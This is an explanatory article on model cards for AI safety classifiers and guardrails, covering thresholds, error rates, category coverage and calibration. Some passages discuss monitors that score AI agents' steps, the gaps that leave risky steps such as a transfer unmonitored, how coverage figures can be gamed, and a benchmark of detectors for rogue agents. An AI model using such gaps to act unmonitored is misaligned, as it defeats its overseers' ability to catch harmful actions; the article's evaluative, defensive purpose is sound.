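# Model cards for deployed AI safety tools: what they should document and how reviewers use them

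## What is a model card for a safety tool, and who reads it?

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained machine-learning model. It describes what the model is for, how well it did in tests and where it goes wrong. Some of these models are safety tools, which screen what people type into a chatbot, what the chatbot answers, or what users post on a website. A safety tool's card is meant to help people decide how far to rely on the tool.

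A safety classifier is a model that labels content or behaviour as violating a policy or not. The policy is the set of written rules that define a violation. A guardrail is a safety classifier that a company has put into a running product, with an action attached to its label.

### From score to action

Most safety classifiers take a piece of content and compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break the policy. *Conversation—AI*, a slide deck by Vasserman of Google's sister unit Jigsaw, gives the example of a comment telling someone to shut up and calling them an idiot. Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier for online comments, scored it 0.9 for toxicity and 0.1 for threat.

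To use a score, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the tool flags an item, and an action to follow the flag. Two makers of discussion software built on Perspective and chose different actions. By default, The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments* rejects any comment that scores above 0.8, and skips the check if Perspective has not answered within 300 milliseconds. Discourse sends flagged posts to moderators, who judge individual items. Some newer classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves the buyer less to adjust.

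The action taken on a score matters as much as the threshold, because it can change who a mistake hurts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) imagined a classifier that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, people can no longer discuss certain subjects. On a site where moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments appear sooner and everyone else waits. If the site publishes comments in batches, there may be no unfair effect on commenters.

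Guardrails also differ in where they sit. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, a maker of such models, describes two positions around a main AI model. An input guard screens the user's prompt. It can stop a jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get around the main model's safety training) before the main model runs, which also saves the cost of running it. An output guard screens the answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. In a third, older position, a guardrail screens content that people upload, and there may be no main model at all.

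Companies also chain classifiers together. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company uses small, fast classifiers to flag content about biology or self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates input and output filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

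### The four outcomes of a verdict

A verdict can turn out in four ways. The tool can flag a violating item (a true positive) or let it through (a false negative, or miss), and it can flag a harmless item (a false positive, or false alarm) or leave it alone (a true negative). As an invented example, suppose a tool screens 1,000 comments, 100 of which break the policy.

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
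|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the tool flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations (80 out of 125, or 64%). People new to the subject often mix up the last two. More than a third of the flags in this example are false alarms, even though the false positive rate is only 5%, and that proportion would be higher if violations made up a smaller share of the traffic.

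Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through. Artificial Analysis advises buyers to favor whichever error would do less harm in their product. A consumer chat service can tolerate a few missed violations more easily than a stream of wrongly blocked users, but even one miss may be unacceptable in a child-safety service.

### Where model cards came from

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google introduced the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were concerned that researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face recognition, criminal-justice software and comment filters only after the products were in use and the people affected had spoken up. The documentation that came with the models gave buyers very little information. Electronics makers, by contrast, supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different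 test conditions. The paper also pointed to car safety, where testers introduced crash dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

Their remedy was a record of one or two pages in nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes down | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | To spot conflicts of interest and match known bugs to the right version |
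| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | To see quickly whether a planned use is out of bounds, as with a warning label on a toy |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | To learn which of these the developer tested, and why not the others |
| Metrics | Measures and thresholds, with the reasons for choosing them, and the uncertainty | To judge the errors that matter for the product in hand |
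| Evaluation data | Test sets, why the developer chose them, any preprocessing | To check the results, ideally on public data |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise the rough make-up of the data | To guess at biases the model may have absorbed |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination | To find errors that fall on one group and vanish in the average |
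| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable harms, steps against them | To see which risks the developer weighed, including unresolved ones |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data | To know what further testing to do |

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

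Model cards still spread. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 498 had some kind of card and 376 had safety-specific fields.

### The toxicity card

The paper included two example cards, one for a smile detector and one for Perspective's toxicity classifier, so a safety tool was among the first models to get a card. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the classifier was meant to support human moderators and give feedback to people writing comments, and they listed fully automated moderation as a use to avoid. The Coral Project's default of rejecting comments that score above 0.8 is hard to reconcile with that guidance.

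The card's measurements focused on one known problem. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain identities, such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had too few harmless examples to learn the difference. Vasserman listed a sentence announcing the opening of a gay and lesbian film festival. A naively trained model scored it at 0.82, so a website with a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected it.

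To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...") and half harmless ("I am ..."), and filled them with about 50 identity terms to make about 77,000 test sentences. They then needed a measure that did not depend on any one threshold. The usual one is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

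Taken separately for each identity term, though, AUC can hide the very bias in question. If the model adds the same amount to every comment containing "gay", the toxic ones still outrank the harmless ones within that group, and the AUC stays high. So Dixon and colleagues mixed each group's comments with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and computed the AUC of the mixture:

pinned AUC for term *t* = AUC( s(D*ₜ*) + s(D) ), with |s(D*ₜ*)| = |s(D)|

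D is the full set of comments, Dₜ is the set of comments containing the term, and s is a random sample. A harmless comment about gay people now has to rank below toxic comments about anyone, so an inflated score for that comment lowers the figure.

Mitchell and colleagues plotted this measure for identity terms, singly and in combination, on versions 1 and 5 of the classifier. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5, which Jigsaw had retrained to reduce the bias, performed much more evenly across terms. They concluded that developers should update the card with every release. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for a similar comparison between versions 1 and 6. The score for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.96, "homosexual" from 0.85 to 0.98 and "lesbian" from 0.91 to 0.99, while "heterosexual" already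 scored 0.98 in version 1.

The improvement on the template sentences was real, but a buyer could easily have read too much into it. Borkan and colleagues found that the measure is reliable only when every group has the same balance of toxic and harmless examples. When they deleted half the harmless sentences containing "gay", version 1's figure for that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. Template sentences are also much simpler than what people write. The card included a justified warning about this, as Vasserman reported "mixed results" for version 6 on real comments. Because the card gave only a threshold-free measure, a website planning to reject everything above 0.8 could not work out how many harmless comments it would reject or how many toxic ones it would still publish.

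### Model cards and system cards

AI companies also publish system cards, longer reports on a whole AI product, which may describe its guardrails in passing. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, OpenAI explained that it used the term "model card" rather than "system card" because other people would build the models into many different systems and decide for themselves how to keep those systems safe. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards, makes the related point that the model is a small part of a working system, which also includes interfaces, infrastructure and oversight.

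A classifier's developer can report how the model performs on a test set, but does not know what threshold a customer will set, what will happen to flagged items, or whether the product will allow content through when the classifier is slow to respond. These are properties of the guardrail, and only the company that runs the product can document them.

### Who reads the card

Mitchell and colleagues expected a wide range of people to read model cards, from software developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions. For a safety tool, the most important readers are reviewers, meaning anyone who decides whether, where and how far to rely on the tool.

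A buyer needs to know whether a tool covers the relevant harms and languages before choosing one or deciding to do without. The integrator who builds the tool into a product decides where to place it, what threshold to set and what action should follow a flag. An internal safety team has to staff the human review of flagged content. At the rates in the invented example, moderators at a site with a million comments a day would receive 125,000 flags a day, 45,000 of them false alarms. Auditors later check whether the tool performs as its developer claimed. A regulator may never use the tool, but uses the card to decide what to ask the company that runs it.

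All of them depend on the card more than they would with most other software, because a safety tool's worst errors are hard to see. In the table above, the operator's logs show the 125 flagged comments. Moderators can review these and find that 80 were violations, which is enough to calculate precision. The 20 missed violations are among the 875 unflagged comments. To find them, the operator would have to pay people to read unflagged comments, of which only about one in 44 is a violation, and far fewer where violations are rare. Until someone does that, the operator can't calculate recall from its own traffic, or tell whether few flags mean that there were few violations or that the tool missed many.

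Perspective's history fits this pattern. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* recounts that the model did well on its test data and Jigsaw audited the training labels, yet users were the ones who discovered the false alarms on identity terms. Users could see these errors directly. A press report preserved in the AI Incident Database described the sentence "I am a gay black woman" scoring 87% for toxicity. False alarms can also stay hidden, if a site only ranks comments lower and never tells the commenters. Measuring the misses required a purpose-built test. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reported on one by researchers at Oxford and three other institutions, in which Perspective recognised only 66% of hate speech containing a slur.

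In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, which Jigsaw will shut down at the end of December 2026. They credit Jigsaw with being more open than most commercial providers, including by publishing model cards, and warn that the tool's failures are well known partly because of this openness. But they also report that, despite the model cards, the published documentation did not mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text. An insult at the end of a long post therefore did not affect its score, and a website using the tool could not tell this from the score alone.

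## What should the card say the tool is for, and what it detects?

The card should begin with what the tool is for and which content it covers. A reviewer needs these facts before looking at any performance figure, because a good result on short English comments is little evidence that the tool will work for a company that screens long Spanish ones. Such facts also help users work around a tool's limits. For example, a website that knew about Perspective's 501-character limit could have split long posts before scoring them.

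### Intended use

The card should first record the policy that defines the tool's labels, because readers can't interpret a label such as "unsafe" without it. The developer should publish the full definitions, with examples of content that falls just inside and just outside them.

The card should also name the expected users. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, lists engineers, programme managers, developers and the people who write a platform's policies. Some tools are restricted to certain users. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the classifier is available only to organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center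 for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* adds that OpenAI will not give the tool to individual developers who lack training in reviewing such images.

The card should also say what action a verdict may trigger. An operator can log a flagged item, send it to a moderator, block it or report the user to an authority. A false alarm in a log does almost no harm, but a false report can put an innocent person under investigation, so evidence that justifies logging may be far too weak to justify reporting. Google's Content Safety API, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to developers, gives each image or video a priority for review by a moderator, who still makes the decision. A company that deleted accounts based on the same output would be using the tool for a different purpose and would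 need to know much more about its false alarms.

Some tool makers leave the choice of action entirely to the customer. When OpenAI announced gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. That is reasonable for a general-purpose tool, but reviewers then have to work out for themselves which actions the published results can justify.

The card should also list uses to avoid and explain why. Meta's card for its classifier Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces on its model site, warns that the model may lack the current facts needed to recognise defamation, breaches of intellectual property or false claims about elections. Meta recommends more complex systems for products where those harms matter a great deal. A news site can use that warning to set a rule against relying on Llama Guard 4 for election claims. By contrast, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26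 Information for developers* (2026), a short document on the company's free moderation model, says the model is meant to help developers protect their users and lists no uses to avoid.

A card's entries on what a tool is for and what it detects can determine whether anyone adopts the tool. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) report that, in their experience, organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they cannot evaluate them or work out how to integrate them.

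Developers often forget to document what happens when the tool fails to answer. A classifier can crash, respond too slowly or return text that the surrounding software cannot read. A guardrail "fails open" if it then lets the content through, as The Coral Project's plugin does, and "fails closed" if it blocks the content. *WildGuard*, a page in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's guardrail library, gives an example of failing closed. It describes a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI that generates three yes-or-no answers: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. If the library can't find a harm verdict that it needs, it marks the content as invalid and adds a note that it could not read the output.

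The note lets an operator count harmful messages and software faults separately. Failing closed is not always safer, though. On a crisis helpline, a broken classifier that blocked every message would prevent people in crisis from getting help.

### Fixed lists and customer-written policies

Most older classifiers detect a fixed list of harms. The developer writes a policy, people label thousands of examples under it, and the model learns to imitate the labels without access to the policy. OpenAI's guide calls such models "prebaked". The developer has to retrain the model to change a rule.

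Other classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy and the content to check against it. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. A general list of harms probably wouldn't include cheating in games or fake reviews. ROOST describes a faster model of this kind, Zentropi's CoPE-B-A4B, which returns a single yes-or-no token (a word or part of a word) without writing out any reasoning.

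If a tool lets users write their own policy, the results on its card don't show how well it works under a policy that nobody has tested. A test score measures how often the model agrees with labels that people produced by applying a particular policy, and changing the policy changes which labels are correct.

Suppose a forum bans every post that contains a slur, and a classifier gives the right verdict on 95 of 100 test posts. The forum then decides to allow posts that quote a slur in order to report it. If 20 of the test posts do this, the right verdict for those 20 changes from ban to allow. Even if the classifier's verdicts change only on those 20 posts, its new score could be anything from 75 to 100, and we can't tell from the old score where in that range it will fall.

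A policy's wording matters as well as its content. OpenAI advises customers to put instructions, definitions, criteria and examples under separate headings, and to avoid words like "generally" and "usually". Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Two companies that want to enforce the same rule could therefore get different verdicts on the same post because one wrote the rule at greater length. Checking content against several policies at once also led to "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy".

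A card for such a tool can still be informative if the developer publishes the exact text of every policy used in testing, how many policies the model had to apply at once, and a separate result for each. If the results varied widely between policies, performance on a new one would be hard to predict. ROOST notes that safety teams already lack reliable benchmarks for comparing classifiers, and that customer-written policies make the problem harder. It also hosts ready-made "policy packs", including one on teen safety from OpenAI and one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. A developer could test a model on a popular pack and put the results on the card. Those results would apply to customers who use the pack unchanged, but would apply less the more a customer edits it.

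Other customers have to supply the missing evidence themselves. OpenAI's guide suggests checking how the model labels content under a new policy before launch. This can expose definitions that are too broad, but it tests accuracy only if people have independently labelled the same items. The guide also says that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on the task it was trained for. A customer whose policy closely matches a classifier's fixed categories may therefore be better off using that classifier.

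Some tools fall between the two types. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes a classifier, Nemotron Safety Guard, with 23 standard categories. The model receives the list as part of its instruction with every item, and customers can add categories it was not trained on. The card gives one score for each of five test sets, but none of them measures how well the model recognises a category that a customer has added, such as "gambling".

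### Comparing lists of harms

Even fixed lists are hard to compare because developers use the same words for different things. The table compares Llama Guard 4's 14 categories with the 13 in OpenAI's moderation model and those in Nemotron Safety Guard. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron names its categories without defining them.

| Subject | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI's moderation model | Nemotron Safety Guard |
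|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing violent crimes against people or animals | Depicting death, violence or injury | "Violence" |
| Self-harm | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing self-harm | Promoting or depicting self-harm, with separate categories for instructions and for a speaker's own intent | "Suicide and Self Harm" |
| Hate | Demeaning people for traits that include serious disease | Hate based on a list of traits that omits serious disease | "Hate/Identity Hate" |
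| Sexual content | Erotica; prostitution comes under sex-related crimes | Content meant to arouse, and promotion of sexual services | "Sexual" |
| Weapons | Bombs and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unlicensed firearms come under non-violent crimes | No separate category; obtaining a weapon comes under "illicit/violent" | "Guns and Illegal Weapons" |
| Elections | Factual errors about how elections and voting work | No category | "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" |

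A news photograph of a dead soldier is violent under OpenAI's definition because it depicts death, but it falls outside Llama Guard's category unless something in it endorses a crime. The difference over self-harm could matter more. The message "I am going to hurt myself tonight" fits OpenAI's category for a speaker's own intent, but not Llama Guard's definition, which describes responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Llama Guard may flag the message anyway, but a counselling service could not count on that from the definition alone. A buyer who saw only the category name "Suicide & Self-Harm" would probably assume that it covered such messages.

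A reviewer mapping a tool's categories onto an in-house policy should start from the policy, because gaps are easy to miss when starting from the tool's list. For each rule, the reviewer writes down a few borderline examples and looks for a category in the tool's definitions that would catch them. The match may be full, partial or missing. For example, a shop might forbid customers to ask where they can buy a gun. NVIDIA's card includes an example in which the classifier flags a Hindi request for an AK-47 for self-defence under "guns and illegal weapons", so the match looks good. Llama Guard's nearest entry mentions producing unlicensed firearms but not buying them, so it is a partial match at best.

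The reviewer then looks for tool categories with no counterpart in the policy, because these will generate unwanted flags. For example, Llama Guard has a category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A service that gives medical information would have to ignore those flags or be overwhelmed by them. Nemotron Safety Guard's "Needs Caution", "Other" and "Immoral/Unethical" are too vague to map to a policy without definitions. Finally, the reviewer runs the borderline examples through the tool, because a definition describes what the developer intended and the model may have learned something slightly different.

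Shared definitions would save much of this work. Thorn (2026), a non-profit that makes child-safety software, defined its new labels for nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content according to the Universal Classification Schema, which INHOPE developed with partners. Llama Guard's categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, with one added for the abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs).

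### The coverage grid

Four things can change how well a classifier works: content category, language, medium (text, image, audio or video) and place in the system. A reviewer can picture coverage as a grid with a cell for every combination, such as hate in a Spanish prompt or self-harm in an uploaded photo.

The card should have a separate entry for where in the system the tool runs, because one product can run checks in several places. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that check the user's text request, any image the user supplies, and the finished picture before the user sees it. Results from one place may not hold in another. In some of Meta's internal tests of Llama Guard 4, screening prompts reduced safety violations more than screening responses did, but it also led to more refusals. Tool calls and long conversations are easy to overlook. A tool call is an instruction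 from an AI model to other software, for example to send an email or run a program, and may look nothing like the chat messages in a test set. A long conversation can build up to something harmful through messages that each look harmless.

For each combination of category, language, medium and place, the card should separate claimed coverage from tested coverage. Coverage is claimed if the developer lists each of the four as something the tool handles, and tested if the developer publishes a result for that specific combination.

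OpenAI's document on its moderation model comes closer to a grid than most because it has a table showing which media each category covers. Six of the 13 categories, covering self-harm, sexual content and violence, apply to both text and images. The other seven, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, apply only to text, so a buyer can see that the model will not label a hateful picture as hate. The document also gives a score for every category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All of these scores are for text, so the document gives no image results for the six categories that cover images. OpenAI also reports that the latest update improved accuracy across forty languages, but gives no result for any of them.

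Other developers publish averages that span many combinations of category, language and other conditions. Llama Guard 4's first 13 categories make 416 combinations, counting eight languages, two media, and whether the tool is screening prompts or responses. Meta published four sets of results for them, all from screening responses. The model caught 69% of violations in English text but only 43% on average across seven other languages, and a buyer in Thailand cannot tell whether Thai is above or below that average. The code-interpreter category has no published result. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports a single figure for Roblox's voice classifier, 61% recall at a 1% false positive rate, which covers 240 combinations of 30 languages and eight categories.

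No developer could test every cell thoroughly, so a sensible card would concentrate on the combinations that matter most to likely customers. Reviewers still need to see which cells the developer left out, and blanks on the card help them do that. ROOST's moderation software, Coop, includes a model card for every outside tool that connects to it, even where most of the fields would be empty.

Reviewers should also look for contradictions in the basic entries. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron Safety Guard gives the input type as text but lists "String, Video" as the input formats. This is probably a slip, but a buyer who wants to screen video should ask whether the tool supports it.

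### Operating coverage

A classifier can do well in every cell of the grid and still miss content in a product because that content never reaches it. Operating coverage is the part of the grid where the installed classifier receives the content and returns a verdict.

A tool often detects less once it is integrated into other software. *Llama Guard*, another page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, explains that the library supports the text-only Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4, partly because the library's checking function accepts only text. The function takes one user prompt and, optionally, one reply. A developer who read Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 and then installed Llama Guard through this library would have no image screening.

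*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes an automatic check on operating coverage for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. Many developers pair an agent with a monitor, a classifier that scores the agent's steps for suspicious behaviour. The check produces a "monitor-coverage card" for a single run of the agent.

The team running the agent first decides which steps count as risky. By default, every step that uses a tool does. The team must also name the monitor, as the software will not guess its identity. The software then goes through the record of the run and looks for a numerical suspicion score stored with each risky step. From this it calculates

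coverage ratio = risky steps with a score / all risky steps

The card contains the monitor's name, the two counts, the ratio, a list of the risky steps that have no score, and a verdict of "covered", "partial coverage" or "uncovered". Any verdict other than "covered" blocks the release.

Solozobov demonstrates the check on two invented records of a payments agent. In one, the monitor scored all three risky steps, for a ratio of 1.0. In the other, it scored one of three, for a ratio of 0.333, and the card lists the two steps the monitor missed, a transfer and the deletion of a record. Both records name the same monitor, so an auditor who asked only whether the agent had one would have approved both runs.

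The check doesn't test whether the monitor was right, and the card includes a warning about this. A monitor that gave every step a suspicion score of zero would pass. Teams can also raise the ratio by counting fewer steps as risky, so a reviewer should ask to see their definition of a risky step. There is still little evidence for the method. Apart from the invented pair, Solozobov used a related tool to examine four agent records, two of which came from public datasets, and found no reference to a monitor in any of them. It is unknown how often monitored products have gaps like the one in the example.

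### A worked example

Suppose a chain of clinics wants a chat assistant that can answer patients in English and Spanish, accept their photos, and send them text messages by calling a tool. The clinics are considering a classifier whose card lists four categories, twelve languages, and support for both text and images.

The reported results cover less than the card describes. For English, the developer gives separate results for all four categories in replies and for three in prompts, leaving out privacy. For the other eleven languages, it gives one average. For images, the card lists hate and sexual content but has a result only for sexual content. The developer says the classifier accepts whole conversations but tested it on single exchanges, and does not mention tool calls.

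In the grid below, "tested" means the card has a separate result for that cell. "Claimed" means the developer lists the cell as covered without a separate result, and "untested" means the card has neither a claim nor a result.

| Where the content appears | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | Tested | Tested | Tested | Claimed |
| English reply | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
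| Spanish prompt | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Spanish reply | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Uploaded photo | Claimed | Untested | Tested | Untested |
| Text message sent by tool call | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Message late in a long conversation | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |

The tests cover only eight of the 28 cells. Spanish is the most urgent gap, since the average for eleven languages could hide a poor Spanish result. The clinics should label a sample of Spanish messages and run their own test. Until they have evidence on tool calls, staff could approve each outgoing text message. Patients may well upload photos of injuries, and these photos should go to a nurse whatever the classifier returns.

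If the developer defines self-harm as Meta does, the tested cells in the self-harm column concern content that encourages it. The clinics also want to know when a patient is in danger. That needs a separate column, and every cell in it would be untested.

Installation could change the grid again. If the clinics' software passes the classifier only the latest prompt and reply from a long conversation, the developer's claim in the bottom row no longer applies. Before launch, the clinics can submit a harmless test item for each row and check that a verdict appears in the logs.

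## Which performance numbers does a reviewer need?

A filled cell in the coverage grid shows only that the developer ran a test there. To judge whether the result is good enough, a reviewer needs numbers that will apply to the buyer's traffic. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over if the content is similar, but precision usually doesn't because it depends on how common violations are.

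### Precision and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that breaks the policy. Call it p, and write r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Violations make up a share p of the traffic and the tool flags r of them, so correct flags come to pr. Harmless items make up 1 − p and the tool flags f of those, which adds (1 − p)f in false alarms. Dividing correct flags by all flags gives the precision:

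precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a tool has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the results we would expect on a million items from a test set where half are violations, and on a million items from a live service where one in a thousand is a violation.

| | Test set (p = 50%) | Live service (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Violating items | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 450,000 | 900 |
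| Missed | 50,000 | 100 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |
| F1 | 94% | 15% |

The tool is the same in both columns. On the test set almost every flag is right, but on the live service about eleven flags in twelve are false alarms. The last row is a popular summary score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 falls from 94% to 15% only because precision falls. A card should therefore give recall and the false positive rate at a stated threshold, so reviewers can put their own prevalence into the formula. It should also give the test set's prevalence. If a developer published only precision and recall, a reviewer who knows that prevalence can still work out the false positive rate.

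NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* gives an example from January 2024, in which a guardrail asked a language model whether each user message broke the rules. On a test set with 552 harmful messages out of 1,680, the guardrail had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.47. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts with 730 harmful messages out of 10,165, recall was similar at 0.85, but precision was only 0.16, and F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.27. Yet the false positive rate, calculated from these figures, was lower on ToxicChat, at about 35% compared with nearly half on the first set. Both rates are very high, but a buyer comparing F1 scores would have concluded that the tool did much worse on ToxicChat, even though it flagged a smaller share of harmless messages there.

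Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be just as misleading. In the same tests, an early version of Llama Guard had 94.4% accuracy on ToxicChat but caught only 44% of the harmful messages. A tool that never flagged anything would have been 92.8% accurate.

A reviewer needs a detector's false positive rate to interpret its recall. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, compares detectors on a test set where 8.1% of cases are rogue. One detector, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, has a precision of about 60%. Another has 86% recall but a 78% false positive rate, so its precision is 8.9%, close to the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

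Prevalence can also change which of two tools looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble. At a prevalence of 1%, the single detector's precision is 57% and the ensemble's is 13%, even though the main results favor the ensemble. The paper advises operators to set thresholds using their own prevalence.

Finding that prevalence takes some work. If the card gives reliable values for r and f, an operator can estimate it from the share of traffic that the tool flags:

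p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the live-service example, the tool flags 1.089% of items, and correcting for its error rates gives the true prevalence of 0.1%. But a small change in the false positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the true rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply a prevalence of 0.21%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies this correction to an automated judge of customer-service agents and includes a case where it fails completely. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and a flag rate of zero from a tool that misses most problems puts no limit on how many there are. The operator then has to pay people to label a random sample. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 items would contain only about three violations.

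### Threshold curves

A single recall figure and false positive rate describe only one threshold, while a threshold curve shows the recall available at each false positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives such a curve for a guard model before and after extra training, tested on 105 harmful requests that the main model had answered.

| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
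|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before extra training | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |
| Recall after extra training | 47% | 81% | 89% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

A service that could tolerate a 10% false positive rate might find the original guard useful. At 0.1% it would catch nothing.

Large services usually need a low false positive rate, so a card should give recall at a fixed low rate, such as 1%. AUC, the threshold-free measure described earlier, can hide large differences in recall at that rate. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the card for a classifier that detects jailbreaks and similar attacks, reports both measures. From the previous version to the new one, AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, while recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

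Some tools have no usable setting at low false positive rates. In the documentation for its guardrails library, OpenAI reports testing several of its older models on 4,000 conversations, half of them violating. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an AUC of 0.928 and a precision of 96.8% at 90% recall, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. At any threshold strict enough to lower that rate to 1%, the model caught none of the violating conversations.

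Classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are especially prone to missing unsafe items when few false positives are allowed. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier to reason and tested it on nine datasets. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe items, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. When they tightened the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8%. A version that answered without reasoning caught 40.0% at the same false positive rate.

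The cause was overconfidence. As the model reasoned, its scores moved towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. For one harmless message, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. When false alarms score as close to 1 as real violations, no threshold can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports the same problem in a reasoning guard for text and images, which gave 99.8% of items a score of 0 or 1.

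A false positive rate also depends on which harmless items the developer used to measure it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets thresholds that flag about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then applies them to harmless prompts reworded in the style of attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the reworded prompts, and the other monitors flagged between 30% and 40%. A card that reports "1% false positives" should describe the harmless items used to measure it, and ideally give a second figure for difficult ones.

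F1 also depends on the threshold rule. One developer may report F1 at a threshold of 0.5, while another tries every threshold on the test set and reports the best result. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes software that ranks two scores together only if they share a threshold rule, dataset version, metric, label mapping and testing program.

### Calibration

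A reviewer can read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the item breaks the policy only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the items it scores near 0.8 are violations. A tool can rank items well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every score would not change the ranking.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and averages the gaps according to group size:

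ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

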